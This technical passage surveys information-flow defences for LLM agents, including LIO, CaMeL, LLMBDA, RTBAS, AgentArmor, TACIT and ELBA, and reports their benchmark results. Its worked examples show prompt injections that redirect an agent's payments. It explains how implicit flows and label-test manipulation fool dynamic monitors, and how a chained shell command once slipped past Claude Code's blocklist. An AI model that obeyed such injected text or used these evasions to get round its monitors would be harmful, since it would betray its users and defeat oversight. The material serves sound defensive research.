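LIO is coarse-grained, meaning one label covers a whole computation. A fine-grained monitor gives every value its own label, so an email's verified sender address can be T while its body is U. But somebody has to label everything. Vassena and colleagues point out that a programmer with many structured inputs will get some labels wrong, and that one label that is too low can defeat the whole scheme.

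*Types for Information Flow Control* (Rajani and Garg, 2018) showed that fine-grained and coarse-grained type systems are equally expressive, which had been an open question for years. Rajani and Garg translated well-typed programs from each style into the other and proved that the translations preserve both the programs' types and their meaning. The translation from fine to coarse is the surprising one, because fine-grained systems look more expressive. It works only if the coarse system has something like `toLabeled` to limit how far a label spreads.

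Vassena and colleagues proved the corresponding result for monitors in about 4,000 lines of Agda, a proof checker. Their result covers programs that inspect labels as they run. Their translation into the coarse language wraps every value in an explicit label and turns every function into an LIO-style computation. The reverse translation needs an extra construct in the fine-grained language, `taint`, which reproduces the coarser tracking by raising pc while one expression runs. They could also derive each language's noninterference theorem from the other's.

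So a coarse monitor can be as precise as a fine one if the programmer divides the program into small enough computations. Rajani and Garg therefore prefer coarse systems, which need fewer annotations. In an agent, however, the programmer cannot divide the call to the language model. Neither kind of monitor can track information flow inside the call, so both must label the reply based on the call's inputs.

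### CaMeL and the branch it does not take

CaMeL is a fine-grained design that keeps the planner away from untrusted text. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a program in a subset of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches metadata to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an account number, a quarantined model extracts it and returns it as a value. At each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' metadata against the tool's policy.

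This closes the gap in Willison's two-model pattern. When the stranger's account number reaches the payment tool, its metadata still lists the email as its source, so the policy can block the payment.

CaMeL also tracks some implicit flows. Garby and colleagues consider a program that emails an attacker if the customer's account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks it, because the condition depends on a secret and the interpreter records this in pc while the branch runs. But if the branch changes a variable instead of calling a tool, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the branch runs. Fenton's 1974 paper *Memoryless Subsystems* already contained an example of this gap, which Denning rewrote as ordinary code.

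Here is the same trick applied to Ana's payments. It is a disguised version of Trigger, the program that pays a genuine supplier when an email contains "final reminder":

```
wait := true; go := true;
if contains(body, "final reminder") then wait := false else skip;
if wait then go := false else skip;
if go then pay(SUPPLIER, 4800) else skip
```

Suppose a monitor labels each new value with the join of pc and the labels of its inputs, and leaves the labels of all other variables unchanged. The two possible runs are as follows.

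| Line | The email contains the phrase | The email lacks the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `wait` and `go` are true, both T | `wait` and `go` are true, both T |
| 2 | The assignment runs under pc = U, so `wait` is false, U | The program skips the assignment, so `wait` is still true, T |
| 3 | The program skips the assignment, so `go` is still true, T | The assignment runs under pc = T, so `go` is false, T |
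| 4 | pc = T, and the payment goes out | The program skips the payment |

The email alone decides whether Ana pays, but the monitor never detects untrusted data reaching the payment. In each run it mislabels one variable that the program left unchanged. On the left, `go` should be U, since it stayed true only because `wait` had become false. On the right, `wait` should be U, since it would have changed if the email had contained the phrase. A purely dynamic monitor cannot update a variable's label for an assignment that the program doesn't execute. Hunt and Sands' type system examines both branches, labels `wait`, then `go`, then the last pc U, and rejects the program.

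LIO avoids the problem by tracking labels coarsely. To test the email's text, the program must first open it with `unlabel`, which raises cur to U in both runs, so LIO blocks the payment in both. LIO's ordinary variables keep their initial labels. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that naively adding variables with changeable labels can open a high-bandwidth covert channel, and they extend LIO to handle such variables safely.

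### Stopping the upgrade

Austin and Flanagan proposed the standard repair for fine-grained monitors in 2009. It is usually called no-sensitive-upgrade, and for integrity it says:

an assignment to x under pc may run only if pc ⊑ the current label of x.

In the left-hand run, the second line tries to assign to `wait`, which is T, while pc = U, so the monitor stops the program. The right-hand run finishes. Neither run makes a payment, so the email no longer affects whether money leaves the account. It does affect whether the program finishes, which termination-insensitive noninterference allows.

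The repair also stops harmless programs:

```
note := "new invoice";
if contains(body, "final reminder") then note := "urgent" else skip;
show(note)
```

This program only changes text on Ana's screen, and `show` accepts any label, so Hunt and Sands' system accepts the program. A monitor with no-sensitive-upgrade stops it whenever the email contains the phrase. The programmer can prevent this by giving `note` the label U on the first line, but has to anticipate the problem, and testing may miss it if no test email contains the phrase.

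A cleverer monitor might be expected to accept both this program and everything else that Hunt and Sands accept. Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010) that no purely dynamic monitor can do so and remain sound. The disguised Trigger program is enough to see why. Make two variants of it:

- In Never, replace `wait := false` on the second line with `skip`. Then `wait` is always true, `go` always becomes false, and the program never pays.
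- In Always, replace `go := false` on the third line with `skip`. Then `go` stays true, and the program always pays.

Both variants are secure, and Hunt and Sands' system accepts both, so a monitor that matches it must let them run to the end. The original executes exactly the same commands as Never if the email lacks the phrase, and the same commands as Always if the email contains it. A monitor whose decisions depend only on executed commands must therefore let both runs of the original finish too, even though the email's content determines whether the program pays.

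A monitor can avoid this limitation by also reading the code it skips. Before a conditional with an untrusted condition, this hybrid monitor raises the labels of all the variables that either branch might change. This is feasible for an agent like CaMeL, whose interpreter has the planner's whole program. A plain agent loop has no skipped branch to read, because the model never writes down the calls it would have made if the email had been different. The safe approach there is to base the label of each action on everything the model has read so far.

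### Conversations with labels

LLMBDA, the small language of Garby and colleagues, makes that rule part of the definition of a program. Besides the usual functions and data, a program has a current conversation with a model, and the conversation has a label of its own. Four operations act on it:

- `send e` adds the value of e to the conversation and joins its label into the conversation's label. If the value is a record or a list, the labels on all its parts count.
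- `recv` draws a reply from the model given the conversation so far, parses the reply as code and runs it with pc equal to the conversation's label.
- `fork e` runs e, then restores the conversation to what it was before and keeps only the value.
- `clear` empties the conversation and resets its label to pc.

Under the rule for `recv`, a reply carries the label of everything in its context. Anything computed by code in the reply also carries that label, even if an injected instruction caused the model to write the code. If the stranger's email is in the conversation, the reply may contain a well-formed call to `pay`, but the call runs under pc = U and the payment tool's label check stops it. The theorems hold regardless of how the parser treats a malicious reply.

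The two-model pattern then needs no special architecture. To summarise the email, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the email and receives the summary. The summary has label U, but the original conversation stays at T because it never contained the email. This applies the technique behind LIO's `toLabeled` to a model's context.

Fenton's trick also works on a conversation, because a skipped branch can leave it unchanged like any other variable. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. If the secret is false, the second message is never sent, and without a further check the conversation would still count as public when the model answers. LLMBDA applies no-sensitive-upgrade by requiring pc ⊑ the conversation's label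 for each `send`, so the run stops at the second message if the secret is true. The program could avoid the stop by sending something secret to the conversation before the test, which would make the conversation's label secret in both cases.

Programs can also test whether a value may flow to a given label, and tools need this test for their policies. LIO's `labelOf` makes a program more tainted each time the program inspects a sensitive label. LLMBDA instead labels the test's answer with the join of pc and the policy's label, regardless of the tested value's label. Trusted code can therefore still use the answer when the program tests whether a value may flow to T.

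### Noninterference for random programs

Models give random replies, so the guarantee has to compare probabilities. For an LLMBDA program that reads an email, let μ(q) be the probability of trusted result q when the email is the fake invoice, and ν(q) the probability when it is the canteen menu. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the program gives no result, which includes runs stopped by a failed label check.

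Two such distributions are compatible if there is a third, ω, whose probabilities also add up to at most 1, with

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q.

The main theorem is that if two starting points differ only in data above a chosen label, the distributions of results visible at that label are compatible. It holds for any lattice and for every program in the language that doesn't use `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted.

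Suppose that with the invoice the program pays with probability 0.60, declines to pay with probability 0.30, and gives no result with probability 0.10. With the menu, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The larger probabilities of paying and declining add up to 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, so the two distributions are compatible. If the menu had instead led to paying with probability 0.40 and declining with probability 0.55, the sum would have been 1.15, which the theorem rules out. Compatible distributions could become identical if the program finished more often in both cases. If it always finishes in both cases, they are already identical.

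The definition also limits how much an attacker can gain from unfinished runs. Write d(μ) and d(ν) for the two probabilities of no result. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2.

In the example, the left side is ½(0.05 + 0.10) = 0.075 and the right side is also 0.075, so the bound can be exact. If an agent rarely hangs or hits a refusal, the stranger has very little influence on trusted results. The bound is much weaker for an agent whose calls the monitor often blocks. If one email always stops the program and another never does, the bound allows a difference of one half. It also covers only a single execution, and the leak can grow if something outside the language keeps restarting the program, as CaMeL's retry loop does.

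Garby and colleagues first tried comparing probabilities only among runs that finish, but found that this was the wrong definition. They took their final definition from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki, and it matched a condition that Smith and Alpízar had already studied for programs that make random choices. Smith and Alpízar proved their result by cutting the secret-dependent parts out of the program's text. That isn't possible when a model writes some of the text during the run, so Garby and colleagues make the cuts while the program runs. They define a second way of executing LLMBDA, with 76 rules, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above the observer's and substitutes a dummy value.

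This skipping version is at least as likely as the real one to finish with each visible result. It also behaves identically on two inputs that differ only in hidden data, because it never computes with that data. Its distribution can therefore serve as ω for both inputs, which is enough for compatibility.

The theorems and the interpreter, which calls the model, are both written in Lean. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's results follow the distribution the theory describes, provided the probabilities of the model's replies depend only on the conversation. A model service that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption, and `fork` and `clear` would no longer isolate anything. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. LLMBDA is strict, however, because one untrusted sentence in the model's input makes the entire reply untrusted, even if that sentence had no effect on the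 reply.

### Running the model again on less

Costa and colleagues say that giving a model's reply the combined labels of everything in its context is sound but may be too conservative. If a search returns the official installation guide for some software and a stranger's blog post with the same command, the answer is labeled U (untrusted), even though the guide alone would have been enough to produce it. A more permissive method would have to show that the blog post did not affect the answer.

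Asking the model which documents it used is a poor way to find out, and an attacker could influence the answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use a test followed by a second run:

1. Run the model on all the documents C and get an answer y.
2. For a less restrictive label L′, keep only the documents whose labels flow to L′. Measure how much less likely the model finds y with those documents alone, using perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text.
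3. If the loss is within a tolerance λ, try still less restrictive labels. Otherwise go no further down that path.
4. Run the model again on the documents for the chosen label, and return the new answer y′ with that label.

The fourth step provides the safety, because the blog post isn't in the context when the model writes y′. This holds even if the test in steps 2 and 3 is wrong or a malicious document manipulates it. A mistake can still make the output worse, because y′ may leave out something that y contained.

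On a set of artificial questions, each with 14 documents and about 16,000 possible label combinations, the test found exactly the right labels 86% of the time with both the small and large versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Asking the model to name its sources succeeded 2% of the time with the small version and 13% with the large one. On news articles, the small version reached the correct less restrictive label in about 57% of the cases where one existed. In 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a better label, the test improved the label in at least 17 of those 20.

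The method needs few extra calls with two labels, but with many incomparable labels the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents, though it never exceeds the size of the lattice. The results also depend heavily on λ, and the best value differed between the artificial questions and the news articles.

The safety argument has a subtler weakness. The text of y′ depends only on permitted documents, but the decision to use L′ came from a test that read all the documents. A stranger can therefore write a document that makes the test fail, so that the answer keeps the label U. If the only consequence is a refused payment, this is the same kind of leak as a program that stops, which termination-insensitive noninterference allows. But if the program does something else when the label is U, the stranger has chosen which action it takes, much as in Fenton's example.

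*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea at every step of an agent's loop. Before the model chooses its next tool call, a screener marks the parts of the history that seem relevant. The system joins their labels and hides every part of the history whose label does not flow to the joined label. The model then chooses a call based on what is left. If the joined label violates the tool's policy, the system asks the user to confirm the call. Otherwise, the call goes ahead.

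They built two screeners. One uses a language model to judge relevance. The other uses a small open model to measure how much attention each part of the history receives, and a trained classifier judges relevance from those measurements, with 81% accuracy on test data. Again the system tolerates mistakes. If the screener wrongly marks the stranger's email as relevant, Ana gets an unnecessary question. If it wrongly marks the email as irrelevant, the system hides the email from the model, which may then lack information it needs. But the choice of label still depends on the whole history, so the weakness in Siddiqui and colleagues' method applies here too.

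On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, utility fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the attention screener. The drop without attacks was much larger in the Slack environment, where utility fell to 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. Many Slack tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it, and the test skipped every suspicious call instead of asking a user. RTBAS could not stop one injection in text that the user had written, because that text had the label T.

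Zhong and colleagues also tried 37 tasks involving private data. Asking before every call led to needless confirmations in 30% of cases. The judge reduced this to 8%, and the attention screener to 16%. But both screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of a task in the banking environment.

### Rebuilding a program from the trace

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, leave the agent's loop and context unchanged and try to recover a program from what the agent does. AgentArmor, their system at ByteDance, records each prompt, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph. Some edges are easy to draw, such as the one from a tool's parameter to the tool. A dependency analyser, which itself relies on a language model, infers the edges that represent influence through the model, such as from a line in a downloaded file to the agent's next command. A registry adds known information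 about each tool and data source, and a type system works out labels for the nodes and checks them before the next tool runs.

This represents an ordinary agent as a program that a type checker can handle, and the labels are more precise than if every message were assumed to influence every later action. But the type system can follow only the edges that the analyser draws. Suppose the analyser decides that Ana's payment came from her request when it came from the stranger's email. The payment then has label T, and the check passes. In RTBAS the same mistake would have hidden the email before the model chose the call, whereas here the model has already read and acted on it. A stranger who can write text that misleads the analyser can therefore defeat the check.

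AgentArmor gives up noninterference to keep the agent's context intact. Its results on AgentDojo are consistent with that tradeoff, since attacks still succeeded in 3% of cases on average and utility fell by only about 1%.

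## Making the agent write programs that type-check

AgentArmor has to reconstruct a program from an agent's actions because an ordinary agent never writes one. The alternative is to take away the agent's tools and let it act only by submitting code, which a compiler must accept before any of it runs. In SPA, the agent submits one complete plan. In two other designs from 2026, it submits a few lines at a time and reads the result before deciding what to write next, so it keeps the flexibility of the ordinary loop.

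Both designs use an existing language's compiler instead of a special interpreter like CaMeL's. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, built TACIT on Scala, a language that runs on the Java platform. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built ELBA on Haskell. (The first version of their paper called the system TypeGuard and had different figures.)

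### Functions whose types list their permissions

In TACIT, a capability is an ordinary program variable, such as a handle on a folder or on a set of web hosts. The compiler tracks which functions can use it through capture checking, which adds a capture set to a type, so A^{c₁, …, cₙ} is the type of A values that may use capabilities c₁ to cₙ.

Suppose `bank` is a capability for making payments.

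- `(x: Int) => x * 2` has type `Int -> Int`, with an empty capture set.
- `(x: Int) => bank.pay(SUPPLIER, x)` has type `Int ->{bank} Unit`, because its body uses `bank`. (`Unit` is the type of a result that carries no information.)
- `Int => Int`, with a double arrow, is the type of functions that may capture anything.

A function that captures nothing is called pure. If every operation with an outside effect needs a capability, then a pure function that receives only plain data can only compute a result. It can't pay anyone, write a file or contact a server. Odersky and colleagues use the term local purity for the ability to enforce this on one part of a program while the rest keeps its capabilities.

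Capture sets are ordered by inclusion, and a function with a smaller capture set can be used wherever a function with a larger one is accepted. The sets of possible writers in provenance labels have the same structure, but they describe data, while a capture set limits what a piece of code can do.

Writing the sets into types also makes the check fast. CaMeL's subset of Python doesn't allow user-defined functions. Once a program can pass functions around freely, working out precisely where data may flow is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. TACIT's compiler avoids that analysis and can check functions one at a time, because each function's type lists what the function captures.

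Capabilities also expire. To work with files, the agent's code calls `requestFileSystem("/accounts")` followed by a block, and the code inside the block has a file-system capability for that folder. The block could return something that still holds the capability after it expires, such as a function that writes to a file when called later. That function would have the type `() ->{fs} Unit`, where `fs` is the capability. The type of a block's result may not include the capability that the block received, so the compiler rejects the program. Scala's documentation introduces capture checking with a similar problem, in which a method opens a log file, passes it to some code and then closes it. It also warns that the feature is still "highly experimental and unstable".

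### A wrapper that only pure functions can open

TACIT uses purity mainly to keep secret data from reaching the model itself. Suppose Ana's accounts folder contains a payroll file, and the model behind her assistant runs on another company's servers. Ana wants the assistant to work with the payroll, but the salaries must not appear in the model's context.

Files in folders that the user marks as secret therefore arrive in a wrapper. Reading one gives a value of type `Classified[String]` instead of `String`, and the agent's code has no operation to take the text out. It can only transform the contents:

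`map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]`

The single arrow means that `map` accepts only a pure function, which it runs on the hidden contents before wrapping the result. Since the function has no capabilities, it can only return a result, which stays hidden too. Printing a wrapped value gives `Classified(****)`.

This also handles implicit flows without a pc label. A program can test a secret only inside the function it passes to `map`, because it has no plain value to test anywhere else. Whichever branch runs, that function can't make a payment or change a public variable, which is the same restriction a secret pc would impose.

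For work that needs a language model, such as summarising, TACIT provides a function called `chat`, which calls a second model that the user trusts with secrets, typically one running locally. Given a `Classified[String]`, it returns a `Classified[String]`. This reverses one aspect of Willison's two-model pattern, since the second model is trusted with text that the agent must not learn, instead of being quarantined with text that might corrupt the planner.

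### A program that compiles and one that doesn't

The following program summarises the payroll for Ana:

```
requestFileSystem("/accounts") {
  val payroll = readClassified("/accounts/secrets/payroll.txt")
  val summary = chat(payroll.map(s => s"Summarise: $s"))
  writeClassified("/accounts/secrets/summary.txt", summary)
}
```

1. `payroll` has type `Classified[String]`.
2. The function inside `map` only adds a word in front of the text. It captures nothing, so its type is `String -> String` and `map` accepts it.
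3. `chat` receives a wrapped prompt and returns a wrapped summary.
4. `writeClassified` accepts the wrapped summary because the destination is also in a secret folder.

The compiler accepts the program, and the model that wrote it never sees a salary. Now suppose an injected instruction has persuaded the model to copy the payroll into an ordinary file that it can read afterwards:

```
requestFileSystem("/accounts") {
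  val payroll = readClassified("/accounts/secrets/payroll.txt")
  val out = access("/accounts/notes.txt")
  payroll.map { s => out.write(s) }
}
```

1. `out` is a handle on a file, so it counts as a capability.
2. The function inside `map` uses `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} Unit`.
3. `map` requires a function with an empty capture set. The compiler reports that the capability `out` cannot flow into the set {}, and nothing runs.

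Replacing `out.write(s)` with `println(s)` fails for the same reason, since printing also needs a capability. Opening a new file-system block inside `map` fails for this reason too.

The agent receives the compiler's error message and can try again. The message doesn't reveal the secret because the program never ran.

### What the user can see

TACIT has two output channels so that Ana can read the summary without revealing it to the agent. When the agent's code prints an ordinary value, the agent and the user receive the same text. When it prints a `Classified` value, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the contents.

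The wrapper persists across turns. If Ana then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result. Ana sees the number, while the agent sees asterisks. The file-system capability from the earlier turn has expired, but the wrapped summary is only data, so the agent may keep it.

Odersky and colleagues argue that run-time tracking systems such as CaMeL lose their markers once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this by keeping the secret text out of the agent's conversation. As in Willison's pattern, though, the summary Ana reads can still contain a stranger's fake instruction.

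### Safe mode

All of this fails if the code can make the compiler forget a capability. An unchecked type cast, for example, could present a function of type `String ->{out} Unit` as one of type `String -> Unit`. A page of official documentation, Scala's *Safe Mode*, describes a subset of the language that rules this out. Code in safe mode may not use:

- unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches,
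- the library module of unsafe capture operations,
- annotations that switch checks off,
- reflection, which lets a program inspect and call other code at run time,
- global objects, unless their own implementation is safe.

Safe mode also requires capture checking throughout, including for changes to variables.

Some library code has to break these rules internally. A programmer can mark such a module `@assumeSafe`, which makes it available to the agent without further checks by the compiler. One documented example is a mail module that shows the user each message and sends it only if the user agrees. The agent's code can call this module but not the ordinary mail module. `@assumeSafe` resembles Ørbæk and Palsberg's `trust`, except that only the library's author can write it.

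Exceptions are a known gap because they can carry information out of a function, but almost any operation can raise one, such as a division by zero, so tracking them all in types would be impractical. Scala instead relies on the caller to wrap untrusted code so that an exception becomes an ordinary value at run time. In one set of TACIT's tests, the system hid any exception raised inside `map`, including its message, so a failed computation looked to the agent like a success while the user's channel stayed empty.

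TACIT didn't always use the compiler's safe mode. The March 2026 documentation in its code repository, lampepfl's *TACIT*, describes a validator that searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and a plan to move to the official safe mode. A later copy of the documentation, Glama's *TACIT*, lists safe mode as on by default, in addition to the validator. The change matters because a search for forbidden patterns misses any pattern that nobody thought to include.

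The agent must also have no other way to act, because an agent that could run shell commands directly could read the payroll without writing any Scala. Coding assistants such as Claude Code come with their own file, shell and network tools, and lampepfl recommends switching these off.

### How TACIT did in tests

Odersky and colleagues built a benchmark around a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and internal documents. They combined 12 user tasks with 10 planted injections to make 120 trials. Some injections were disguised as developer notes, and others were fake tool errors requesting credentials or pieces of Scala that would read the secrets directly. Another 11 trials had no injection, but the user's own request was malicious. In five, the user asked outright for secrets, and in six, the user gave a pretext, such as a system administrator's emergency.

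Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Secure, wrapped | Secure, plain text | Tasks done, wrapped | Tasks done, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

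The type system should deliver 100%, so that result mainly confirms that the implementation worked. The plain-text column shows how the models did without the type system's protection. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections and failed on only two of the malicious user requests, so the wrapper made a difference for it only when the user was the attacker. MiniMax leaked secrets in 3 injection trials and in 8 of the 11 malicious requests.

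Task completion on the 120 injection trials was no lower with the wrapper, but the wrapper probably didn't make Sonnet much better at its job. Odersky and colleagues suggest that the 83.3% may be an artefact, because with plain text, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing.

It was also unclear whether models could write this kind of Scala, since their training data contains little of it. Odersky and colleagues tested this by comparing TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

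| Model | Interface | Airline | Retail | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Tool calls | 43.8% | 53.3% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | TACIT | 45.2% | 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Tool calls | 58.4% | 75.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | TACIT | 61.0% | 77.5% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Tool calls | 57.8% | 74.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | TACIT | 58.6% | 75.5% | not tested |

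TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher in all six customer-service comparisons, perhaps because typed results and compiler errors give a model clearer feedback than raw tool output. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved about five fewer of the 300 issues.

On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of code snippets needed a retry after the compiler rejected them, depending on the model and domain, and those usually compiled after one or two more attempts. The common errors were coding mistakes rather than attempts to leak information. Models failed to handle a value that might be missing, or wrote a price with a dollar sign in a string where Scala expects a variable name after the sign.

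These tests measure how writing Scala affects the agent's performance, and only the benchmark with secrets measures the effect of the wrapper. Odersky and colleagues also adapted all four AgentDojo environments to TACIT. In this version, tools that read mail, files, messages or web pages return `Classified` values, so the agent never sees the planted text. Across 1,926 trials with two models, the benchmark counted one attack as successful. The user had asked to book one hotel, and an injected review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo scored the mention of the other hotel's name as a success for the attacker.

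The share of tasks completed varied much more. The CaMeL figures come from CaMeL's own paper.

| Environment | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable. That seems fair for Gemini, except on travel tasks, where CaMeL failed almost completely. But with o4-mini, TACIT scored 29 points lower than CaMeL on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks.

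Setting up TACIT also takes some expertise. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Each new domain needs typed descriptions of its tools, which took a few hundred lines per τ²-bench domain.

### An agent call with a type

Zhou and colleagues start from the application that surrounds the agent. A developer's program calls the agent like any other function, and the call has a type:

agentₜ : Defs → Prompt → Option t

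Defs is the set of functions the agent may use, and t is the type of the result the developer wants. The model writes a single Haskell expression. If the expression type-checks at type t, it becomes part of the developer's program and runs. If not, the compiler's error goes back to the model, which tries again. After too many failures the call returns no result, which is why its type is Option t rather than t.

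This makes the return type a form of policy. If the developer asks for a `String`, the agent's code can compute text but cannot access files. Haskell separates values from actions, so code that writes a file has a different type, such as `IO ()`. The developer can also define narrower action types that each permit only certain operations, and ask the agent for one of those.

Zhou and colleagues prove that agent calls add no loopholes of their own. Write traces(e) for the set of sequences of observable tool calls that a program e can make. A property P is guaranteed by a type t if

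P(traces(e)) holds for every program e of type t.

Every such guarantee in the original language also holds in the language with agent calls. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that queries the model, parses the reply, type-checks it and runs it. The resulting program is in the original language and has the same type and traces, so the original guarantee applies. Generated code may contain further agent calls, but each call has a limit on how deeply it can nest, and the proof uses induction on that limit.

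The theorem therefore guarantees only what Haskell's types already guarantee. It also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues say that randomness doesn't matter for the properties they study, and that where it does matter, caching the replies would make the model deterministic.

### A provenance label made from a hidden constructor

One case study uses types to record where a value came from. The agent has to search the web and write a bibliography on a topic in computer science. Models sometimes invent references or details in them, and a made-up DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) looks just like a real one.

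In ELBA, the entries have the type `Trusted Bib`. A Haskell library can export a type like this without exporting its constructor, the function that builds values of that type. Such a type is called abstract or opaque. The agent's code can store, sort and choose among `Trusted Bib` values, but it can't build one from text that the model wrote. It can only get them from the library's retrieval functions. The type is therefore a provenance label that the compiler checks without any information-flow rules, and the label needs no storage or computation at run time.

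Zhou and colleagues ran 100 bibliography tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and counted a citation as hallucinated if its authors, year or DOI were wrong. An ordinary agent with a web search tool hallucinated 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA hallucinated none of 925. The ordinary agent also used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as many input tokens as ELBA.

The same method works for Ana's payments. `pay` can require a `Trusted Account`, a type whose values come only from a function that looks up a supplier in the firm's ledger. Redirect, the program that takes an account number from the stranger's email, then fails to compile because the number is plain text. Copying the number digit by digit with conditionals also fails, because the program has no constants of type `Trusted Account` to assign.

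Trigger, however, compiles. It pays a genuine supplier if the email contains "final reminder", and the supplier's account comes from the ledger. The abstract type guarantees the value's origin but does not restrict what influenced the decision to use it, so it is much better suited to preventing invented values than to controlling decisions. A stranger's email could also cause the agent to choose the wrong supplier from the ledger, or to cite a real but irrelevant paper.

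### Paths that the agent cannot make up

ELBA grants file access in a similar way, through an abstract type called `Path`. The developer starts the agent's computation with a root folder, and every `Path` the agent can obtain comes from that root. Reading, writing and listing files all require a `Path`, which makes it a capability. If an injected instruction names a password file outside the root folder, the agent can't read the file because it has no `Path` for it.

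The operator `//` makes a `Path` narrower. If `p` stands for Ana's accounts folder, `p // "2026"` is the subfolder for this year. The compiler can't determine what a string will contain or where a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) will lead, so `//` follows links while the program runs and rejects any result outside `p`.

Many coding agents rely instead on rules about the text of shell commands, which Zhou and colleagues consider brittle. They cite a March 2026 regression in which Claude Code checked only the first part of a chained command against its list of forbidden commands, so an agent could run a forbidden command by putting it second. Even a correct rule against reading a file with a shell command doesn't stop a short Python program from opening the same file. Users also have trouble with the approval prompts because they think in terms of folders, while the prompts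 show long commands.

### Why a subagent cannot do more than its parent

In ELBA, an agent can delegate part of its task by writing a program that calls another agent. The call takes two strings, a task description and some data. The subagent sees only those strings, but it can use the same functions as its parent.

A subagent's authority can't exceed its parent's because the call to the subagent is part of the parent's program, which has to type-check as a whole. Suppose the parent may only perform actions of type `RIO`, which covers file operations under one root. It can ask the subagent for a result of type `RIO String`, which puts the subagent's code under the same limits, or for a plain `String`, which is stricter. It could even ask for an action of type `IO String`, which could do anything on the computer, but Haskell has no safe way to run such an action inside a `RIO` program, so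 the parent could never perform it.

ELBA lets the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools, whereas the two-model pattern gives that model none. ELBA's policy determines which of the tools still work. Odersky and colleagues describe a similar approach for TACIT, in which an agent can pass some of its capabilities to a subagent and the compiler rejects subagent code that needs more. They leave a full test with several agents to future work.

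### When the subagent obeys the attacker

ELBA uses the Haskell library LIO to control decisions as well as origins. LIO keeps a single current label that rises with everything a program reads. The agent must return a computation of LIO's type, and every tool checks the current label before acting.

The program has to open an email to show it to a subagent. Opening it raises the current label, and the subagent's code then runs under that label. So if the stranger's text takes over the subagent, the subagent's payment request fails. An outer agent avoids this restriction by wrapping the call in `toLabeled`, which restores the outer agent's label afterwards and gives it a sealed result. In one example, a subagent drafts a message based on untrusted data. The outer agent hands the sealed draft to a sending tool without opening it, and the tool checks the draft's label against the recipient.

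Zhou and colleagues wrote a policy for AgentDojo's Slack environment that lowers a model's privileges to those of any source it reads, following a rule of thumb that David C passed on.

The policy showed no benefit against the ordinary AgentDojo attacks. Even without policies, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 attacks in each of three formats, in both ELBA and CaMeL.

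Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received data containing an injection, they removed its real task and gave it only the data, so the attacker's text became its instructions. They ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model, for a total of 735 runs per model.

| Model | Resisted, policies on | Tasks done, policies on | Resisted, policies off | Tasks done, policies off |
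|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 351 | 425 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 312 | 460 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 338 | 621 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 294 | 540 | 494 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. AgentDojo's scoring had counted 29 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found no policy violations, since opening the address leaked nothing.

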